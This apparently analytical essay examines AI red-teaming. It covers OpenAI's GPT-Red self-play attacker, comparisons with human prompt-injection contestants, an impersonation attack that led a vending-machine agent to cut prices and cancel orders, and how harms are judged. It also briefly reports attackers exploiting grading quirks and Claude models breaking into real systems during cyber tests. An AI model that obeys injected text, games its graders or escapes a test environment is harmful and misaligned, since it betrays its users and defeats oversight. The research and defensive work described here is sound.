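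GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and they call it the largest safety training run ever documented. GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. Some go directly into a chat, and others go into material that the target reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or a file.

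### How GPT-Red practises

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It then practised by self-play, meaning that the attacker and the models it attacked, called defenders, trained against each other. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The training software picks a task, such as answering a question from company documents, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to a stranger.
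3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises. It can do this repeatedly, and can write programs that produce or test variations.
4. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, the attacker submits one final attack.
5. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
6. The defender comes across the final attack partway through its task and carries on from there.
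7. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Training then makes each of them more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

The defender has to complete its task because it could otherwise become immune to attacks by ignoring everything it reads. The validity checks let an attacker change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not, for example, the user's standing instructions. Otherwise, it could win by editing things that no real outsider could reach.

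In step 3, GPT-Red gets the target's replies, which a file of finished prompts leaves out. Wallace and colleagues measured how much the replies help by giving an attacker model with no special training a fixed number of queries, which it used either for separate attempts or for a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The sequence succeeded on more tasks, and its advantage was clearest when there were many queries. This is direct evidence that a reply can help an attacker choose its next move, which the earlier example with hidden weaknesses only assumed.

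Only the final attack can earn a reward, but training reinforces the whole sequence of steps that led to it, including the tests. GPT-Red can therefore learn useful habits of investigation without anyone describing them. In one published transcript, it wrote several versions of an attack, ran each five times and counted the results. Giving each version the same number of attempts keeps one from looking better just because it was tried more often.

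### Why a single opponent made the attacks narrow

In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Researchers call this mode collapse.

The example with hidden weaknesses helps to explain it. With the same odds as before (80% for the matching attack, 10% for any other, and a probe that is right 90% of the time), suppose each defender has a different weakness, and compare an attacker that always sends the same attack with one that probes first:

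| Number of defenders | Always sends the same attack | Probes, then chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 45% | 73% |
| 9 | 18% | 73% |

With one defender, probing lowers the attacker's success rate, because the attacker already knows which defender it faces and the probe is sometimes wrong. Training against a single defender would therefore remove the habit of probing. With nine defenders, an attacker that probes succeeds about four times as often as one that doesn't, so training would strengthen the habit.

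In self-play the defender also learns, so the best attack changes over time. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip when the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recover as the attacker found another. But at any one moment a single defender still has one best attack, and the attacker gains little from being able to use others. Training only the attacker made mode collapse more likely, and the resulting attackers did well mainly against the defender they had practised on.

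OpenAI's solution was to train GPT-Red against many defenders, especially ones good at resisting different kinds of attack. In an early test, the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which Wallace and colleagues take as evidence that the attacker had tailored them to each defender.

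Some of those failures may be due to chance. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found that a successful attack often failed when repeated on the same model. A fair measure of tailoring would compare how often attacks work on a second defender with how often they work again on the first. The other evidence for variety in GPT-Red's attacks comes largely from researchers reading them, and the experience with imitated chatbots is a reason to be careful about such judgments.

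### Against people on the 2025 challenge

Dziemian and colleagues studied a public contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in late 2025. Contestants wrote prompt injections for AI agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. OpenAI built its own copy of the contest to compare GPT-Red with people. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

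GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without the extra training. It did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without first testing anything on the target. When it could query the target, it did much better, but still worse than GPT-Red.

Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 is more informative than comparing it with people. The two models had the same starting point and could both query the target, so they differed mainly in practice. GPT-Red tended to make more queries, but it also succeeded more often with the same number of queries, so it had apparently learned through practice to use the target's replies better.

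The human figure is harder to interpret. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while the paper refers to an average attack success rate. It can't be the share of the contest's scenarios in which at least one person broke GPT-5.1, because that share was at least 32%. For their benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues kept 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario, so people must have succeeded in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios. However, OpenAI's copy of the contest may not have included every scenario.

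The 13% figure is not the contest's success rate per attempt either, since that was no higher than 8.5% for any model. It is close to the 12.8% of judged submissions that succeeded across all 13 models, but that could be a coincidence. OpenAI may instead have got the figure by rerunning recorded human attacks against GPT-5.1. That would put people at a serious disadvantage, because they had written most of those attacks for other models. Only 109 of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks came from attempts on GPT-5.1.

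### Did people have the same access?

The contestants could see the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which harmful action they had to cause. They could try an attack, watch how the agent responded, and revise the attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, of which 8,648 succeeded.

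GPT-Red got richer feedback than the contestants, though. Contestants got a verdict only after submitting an attack, whereas GPT-Red had a tool that could return judges' scores for a draft. During training, it also often received the probability of each piece of the target's reply. Red-teamers talk about sensing from a refusal that a model is close to complying. These probabilities measure something similar directly, so GPT-Red may not have needed to learn to sense this from the wording alone.

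GPT-Red also had more relevant experience. The scenarios were new to it, but it had practised extensively on OpenAI's models. The contest hid the models' names, so people couldn't use what they knew about GPT-5.1 unless they recognised its behaviour.

The largest difference between the human participants and GPT-Red is effort. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 made about 80 each. They spread those attempts over 13 models and dozens of scenarios, and the prize pool for all participants was $40,000. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave and received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red could work on one target in each scenario, after a training run with more attempts than any person could make.

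The two sides may not have had to meet the same standard either. A contestant usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and also keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Among the models hardest to attack, only about 24% to 46% of the attacks that caused the action also met the concealment requirement, so dropping it would make success roughly two to four times as common. Wallace and colleagues don't specify whether their copy kept that requirement. People faced a similar handicap in the 29-scenario comparison by Nasr and colleagues.

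Even so, the average contestant probably wouldn't have matched GPT-Red. The gap between 13% and 84% is very large, and GPT-5.5 with queries had already beaten the human figure without any practice. But we still don't know how GPT-Red compares with a highly skilled person, because the human figure is an average over everyone's attacks, which hides the few contestants who found unusually powerful ones. One contestant wrote all 63 versions of a template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and three others each found a template that worked in at least five scenarios.

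A better comparison would give new scenarios to the strongest contestants from one round of the contest, with the same target, feedback and number of queries as GPT-Red. Researchers could then plot success against the number of queries. If the experts led after five queries and GPT-Red led after 500, for instance, the experts would still know something that GPT-Red made up for by trying more attacks.

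### Ten harder tasks and a vending machine

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on ten tasks that it had not trained on. In each, the attacker had to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak private data. The attacker could switch between tasks as it chose and apply what it had learned on one to another. GPT-5.5 did the same with identical tools, and each attacker had three separate runs.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept solving harder ones. The researchers plotted successes against the amount of text each attacker had produced, so GPT-Red's lead wasn't simply the result of working longer.

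There were only ten tasks, and OpenAI designed them itself. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that practice adds skill, because the untrained model had the same tools and the same chance to learn as it went. The pattern also makes sense, because a capable model already knows enough standard attacks to break a weak target, and practice should matter most where those attacks fail. It would be useful to see human experts attempt the same ten tasks, since stalling on hard targets seems to separate weaker attackers from stronger ones in the hacking contests.

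The last test was against a real system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had built an agent called Vendy to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers over Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red's objectives were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

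It achieved all three with an attack based on impersonation. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

GPT-Red had practiced on a simulation that closely matched the real machine, and a real attacker would seldom have one. The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system. It provides little evidence about whether GPT-Red is better than people, because neither a person nor the untrained GPT-5.5 attempted the same objectives. A good red-teamer might also well have tried impersonating someone in authority early on, since it is one of the oldest tricks in fraud.

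### The case for bypassing human skill

If practice works this well, developers may not need to capture red-teamers' tacit knowledge at all. An attacker that practises needs only to find out whether each attempt worked, like someone learning to ride a bicycle. Training it doesn't require experts to explain their choices, so it doesn't matter that they can't, or that their explanations are sometimes wrong.

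Practice also addresses two weaknesses of imitation. An attacker in self-play faces defenders that keep changing, so it can't rely on attacks that have stopped working. It also has to recover from its own mistakes to earn its reward. Wallace and colleagues add that collections of existing attacks are too small to train a robust defender, because the defender can learn to resist the particular patterns in the collection and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

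There is some evidence that a red-teamer trained by practice can find attacks people already know. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of attack, which imitates the target's own chain of thought. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found it at around the same time, and contestants had been using attacks of this general kind in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues identified it in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of their 27 strategies, at 4.3%. The discovery was therefore less novel than it sounds, but if the early version of GPT-Red did make it through practice, that is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train red-teamers without human examples.

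The effect on the defender supports the same conclusion. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the model on held-out human attacks from the 2025 contest. None succeeded. (The grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found the grader was wrong.) If GPT-Red had missed an important type of attack that the contestants knew, we might expect some of those attacks to succeed.

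However, the attacks were months old by then, and people had developed them against other models. Attackers who could adapt to GPT-5.6 would be a much harder test. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's copy of the contest.

### What people still supplied

GPT-Red had picked up some of what red-teamers know from text before self-play began. GPT-5.5 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which very probably included discussions of jailbreaks, security research and ordinary persuasion. That was enough for it to match the contest's human figure with a single attack and no practice.

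This head start matters because reinforcement learning needs some early successes. At a success rate of 13%, an attacker has a 67% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is 0.8%, and the attacker would learn nothing from nearly all of its early practice. Human knowledge may have been essential at the start even if GPT-Red later went well beyond it.

People also built the scenarios in which GPT-Red practised, mostly from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. Staff decided where an outsider could insert text, which harmful goals to include and what the attacker was allowed to know. Choosing goals is part of a red-teamer's skill, but self-play did not teach GPT-Red to do it.

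The rules and judges contain human expertise too. In jailbreak training, for example, OpenAI rejected attacks that already included the forbidden content and asked only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Someone had to realise that these attacks would score highly without giving an attacker anything new. Some attackers in the project's experiments exploited ambiguous instructions or quirks in the grading instead of finding a serious weakness. Practice makes an attacker better at whatever the judge rewards, so a mistake in the judge can teach it the wrong skill.

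Prompt injection is unusually well suited to this kind of training because a program can often check whether the target sent the file or ran the command. Jailbreaks are harder to judge because someone has to decide how harmful an answer is, and OpenAI used a detailed scoring guide for that. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that involve images, and attacks that take several turns. Human testers will continue to cover the last two, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

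Those gaps overlap with what the interviewed red-teamers described. Inie and colleagues' participants mostly worked on jailbreaks, often through long conversations, judging when to press on and when to start again. GPT-Red, by contrast, gets its best results when it can test an attack repeatedly and then submit a polished version. It may have learned similar judgement about when to continue or restart its own search, but OpenAI has not shown that it can manage a long conversation as well as an expert.

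Wallace and colleagues also caution in a footnote that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. This is plausible, because self-play rewards an attacker for succeeding within the scenarios it receives and doesn't train it to look for product features that those scenarios leave out. SiliconANGLE quotes Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, as calling it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work", which describes searching for a solution to a problem that somebody has already set.

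A person who finds a new class of attack may now be more useful. Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or general advice about strategy. An expert could therefore supply one good idea, without explaining how they thought of it, and have GPT-Red generate hundreds of variations. Under plain imitation, a developer would need many examples of the expert's work to get comparable results.

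AI companies have continued to pay for human attacks since July. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan's contest ran again in July and August. Reflection, the company behind Beam, and other leading developers are also sponsoring a three-week public contest that offers large prizes for prompt injections against agents in real products. This spending doesn't prove that people find attacks a trained attacker would miss, because companies may want an independent check or publicity. The contest results could help settle the question if each company also ran its best automated attacker on the same agents and published how many of the human discoveries that attacker missed.

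A more direct experiment would fine-tune one of two copies of a model on full records of expert red-teamers at work, then train both copies by self-play. If the two ended up equally good, copying experts would be unnecessary, though it would save computing if the fine-tuned copy improved sooner. If the fine-tuned copy kept finding attacks that the other never found, the experts would have supplied something that practice alone did not. The 2025 contest's logs, which include both failed and successful attempts, would be reasonable training data to start with. Gray Swan has given the full set to the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and has given each company the attacks on its own models.

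## Choosing what to test and judging what counts as a failure

People chose the harmful goals that GPT-Red practised on and wrote the standards its judges applied. An attack success rate measures performance only against the chosen goals and standards, so an attacker can score 100% on a list of harms that leaves out the one that matters most. The rate doesn't measure whether a red-teamer can imagine a harm nobody has listed, predict how a real user or attacker would behave, or tell a serious failure from a trivial one.

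*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, which the company officially established in 2018. It argues that red-teaming needs people and warns against using automated tools to take them out of the process. The paper is good evidence of what skilled testers do, but because it describes the team's own work and doesn't compare people with programs, it is weak evidence that only people can do it.

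### Harms that nobody has listed

Microsoft's team starts from the damage a failure could do and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model might help someone write stories or summarise a patient's medical records, and a mistake in the medical summary is much more dangerous.

Benchmarks help little with a new harm, because they measure harms that somebody has already described. When the team suspected that newer models might be unusually persuasive, it connected one to speech software to build an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. This showed that someone could automate a scam from end to end, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report testing how many people would fall for it.

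Published research mostly tests harms from existing lists. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 reused an existing list of risks, while only four proposed a new one. Reusing a list makes results easier to compare, but it also passes on the list's gaps. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed people who build red-teaming datasets and found that the usual ways of thinking about risk left out the context of use, the type of interaction and the needs of particular users.

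Experts can put some of this knowledge into a benchmark for others to use. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of whether models give dangerous help with chemistry. US government specialists informed its scope and question categories, so anyone who runs the test benefits from their choices, at least until new dangers make the categories out of date.

Microsoft's method of working backwards from damage is also close to a written procedure. A language model could list what a product can do and where people might use it, then suggest what could go wrong in each combination. It would probably produce a longer list than a team of experts, but the hard part is knowing which items deserve attention. There seems to be no published test of whether models can do that. Researchers could give experts and models the same description of an unreleased product, ask each for the ten most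 important harms, and compare the answers with the incidents people report over the following year.

### How real people behave

Most safety researchers assume that the user is trying to break the system, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful response is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident. They have therefore held long conversations with chatbots while playing people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. In another test, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

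These tests depend on knowing what an ordinary person would type, and experts in attacking models may not be the best judges of that. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can reveal real-world failures and unintended uses that expert red-teamers would not anticipate.

Red-teamers also need to know what attackers would bother to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, which need a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that researchers should concentrate on realistic threats. It also gives testing against clear product safety specifications priority over testing for abstract social biases or ethical principles. Clear specifications make results easier to judge, but they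 can't cover harms that their writers never thought of.

Language models can play users too, though the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), models played people with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well they conveyed the intended risk. Newer models may be more convincing, and AI companies have enormous numbers of real conversations to learn from. Those conversations are least useful for a product that has not launched, or for communities that rarely use existing products.

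### Microsoft's outside experts

Some of what red-teamers need is community knowledge in Collins's sense, and a single company is unlikely to have all of it. *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (Siva Kumar, 2025) reports that the team's members together spoke 17 languages by April 2025. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, its safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, even though its later training used only English. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers also have to redefine harm for different political and cultural settings. Translating an English list of forbidden requests would not reveal a local insult or rumour that the list's writers had never heard.

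In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes its two parts. The first is gifts to 18 university labs on six continents to support their existing research. The second is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's own tests when its staff lack knowledge of a particular type of attack, language, culture or technical field.

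The labs study quite different subjects. Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington studies digital safety and how technology becomes part of people's relationships (Pistorius, 2026). NYU's Alignment Research Group works on longer-term concerns about very capable models (NYU, 2026). Each received $25,000. If the other 16 labs received the same, the gifts would total $450,000, which is small for a programme on six continents.

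The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs don't have to test anything for Microsoft. That protects their independence, but it means most direct help with testing will have to come from the specialist network. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the network's size, and it came too early to report any results. The best evidence of the network's value would be a count of serious failures that outside specialists found and Microsoft's staff missed, after both had spent equal time on the same product.

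### Agreeing on violations before the test

Telling serious failures from trivial ones may be the easiest of these skills to write down. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI does it for cyberattacks. Scale AI sells expert red-teaming and evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in making this work look necessary and difficult. Its procedure is still worth examining because other testers could adopt it without hiring the company.

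Before testing, Scale lists eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, and writes rules for scoring. Graders first judge how harmful the request is from the prompt alone, because the same prompt can look more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user given working code still has to find a victim, and a user given only an explanation also has to write the code.

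The two scores determine the severity. If a model supplies a working scanner, Scale rates the finding as medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so an attacker can't hide a dangerous tool by asking for it in pieces. A model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

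In September 2026, Scale used an AI judge to score six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. The worst, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of them, and the two best on less than 1%. Each prompt was a single message. For AI agents, Oathout and colleagues recommend that cyber experts examine what an agent has built before anyone decides how dangerous it is.

Anthropic has published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Graders score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Adding the scores gives a provisional level from 0 to 4. People can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

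Even with a fixed rule, a grader has to know what attackers can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then because no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner can. An AI judge with access to up-to-date information might be able to work out what attackers can already do.

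### When experts disagree

A rubric is less useful if experts apply it differently. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health messages on eight scales. They had detailed descriptions of each score and a 90-minute session to practise and discuss their differences. Even so, only 9% to 30% of the variation in their ratings, depending on the scale, reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and error. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

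The disagreement was smaller than those percentages suggest. On responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, the average deviation was about 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale. If most of the responses were of similar quality, the psychiatrists had little real variation to detect. Their harm ratings are also hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another.

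The clearest disagreement was about whether the AI had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the more lenient one gave a 4.

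Each psychiatrist could state their standard in a sentence, so the standards weren't tacit knowledge. A program could learn to apply either one, but someone would still have to choose between them. Averaging the scores would produce a third standard that neither psychiatrist held. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observations at three public events, raises the same question of who gets to define bad behaviour.

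Experts can agree much more when the questions are more concrete. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, six clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about the user's safety when it needed to. Three of them rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. An AI judge using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.81. A majority verdict is less erratic than individual verdicts, so the higher score doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician.

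All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and had trained together. More importantly, a form can produce agreement by replacing a broad question about safety with a list of things to look for. Clinicians might agree perfectly on whether the chatbot did those things and still miss a harm that isn't on the form.

### What automated judges get right

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges worked well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but less well in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. To see how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies to attacks. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. These are the errors of four of the judges, measured against those labels:

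| Judge | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Only 13 of the 58 successes OpenAI Moderation counted were real, though its total was fairly close to the researcher's 48. It agreed with the researcher on 92% of the replies, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed on 95%.

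Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

OpenAI Moderation's kappa was 0.21, and a judge that labeled everything a failure would score 0. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.81, when given written criteria for harm and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current ones may do better.

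All eight judges agreed that the attack had failed in 918 of the 1,040 cases. They disagreed on 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. Automated judges can therefore save people a lot of work by filtering out obvious refusals, and disagreement between two judges can help identify replies for an expert to review.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The study collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, then tested four others on a balanced selection. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. By the paper's counts, people considered just 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful. (It prints the percentages the wrong way round, but it also says that the lowest harm score was the most common.)

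This result applies to difficult cases, because the study left out everything the original judge had considered safe. The four judges were also older open models. The result is therefore compatible with Wan and colleagues' finding that judges agree on most replies and differ on the few that matter.

Even rare mistakes by the judge can distort an automated search. If a judge wrongly flags an average of one harmless reply in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker that gets 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success.

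In mental health, AI judges err in different directions. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), the AI judge agreed closely with people on whether a model refused and whether it suggested outside help, but less on whether its response was psychologically sound. The judge's soundness scores averaged 0.56 and 0.94 points higher than those of the two human raters. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge caught 92% to 95% of the responses that experts called harmful, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, so it probably also flagged many harmless ones.

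### Which judgements have to stay human?

An imperfect AI judge can still be better than many people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that ratings of equally dangerous content could differ by 100 points when only the wording changed, and attributes this to people reacting to surface features. Wan and colleagues add that someone who can tell whether a piece of code works may be unable to spot a false claim about an unfamiliar country. The alternative to an AI judge is often a person without the right expertise.

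Judging severity is also a promising task for imitation learning because, as in Goldberg's study of clinicians, the expert sees the evidence and chooses among only a few verdicts. Developers should record each expert's verdicts separately, because a model trained on the pooled verdicts would blend incompatible standards.

Companies will often have to use automated judges anyway, because there is too much material for people to read. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read those. But an earlier automated search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*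 (2026). The company came across them only while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator.
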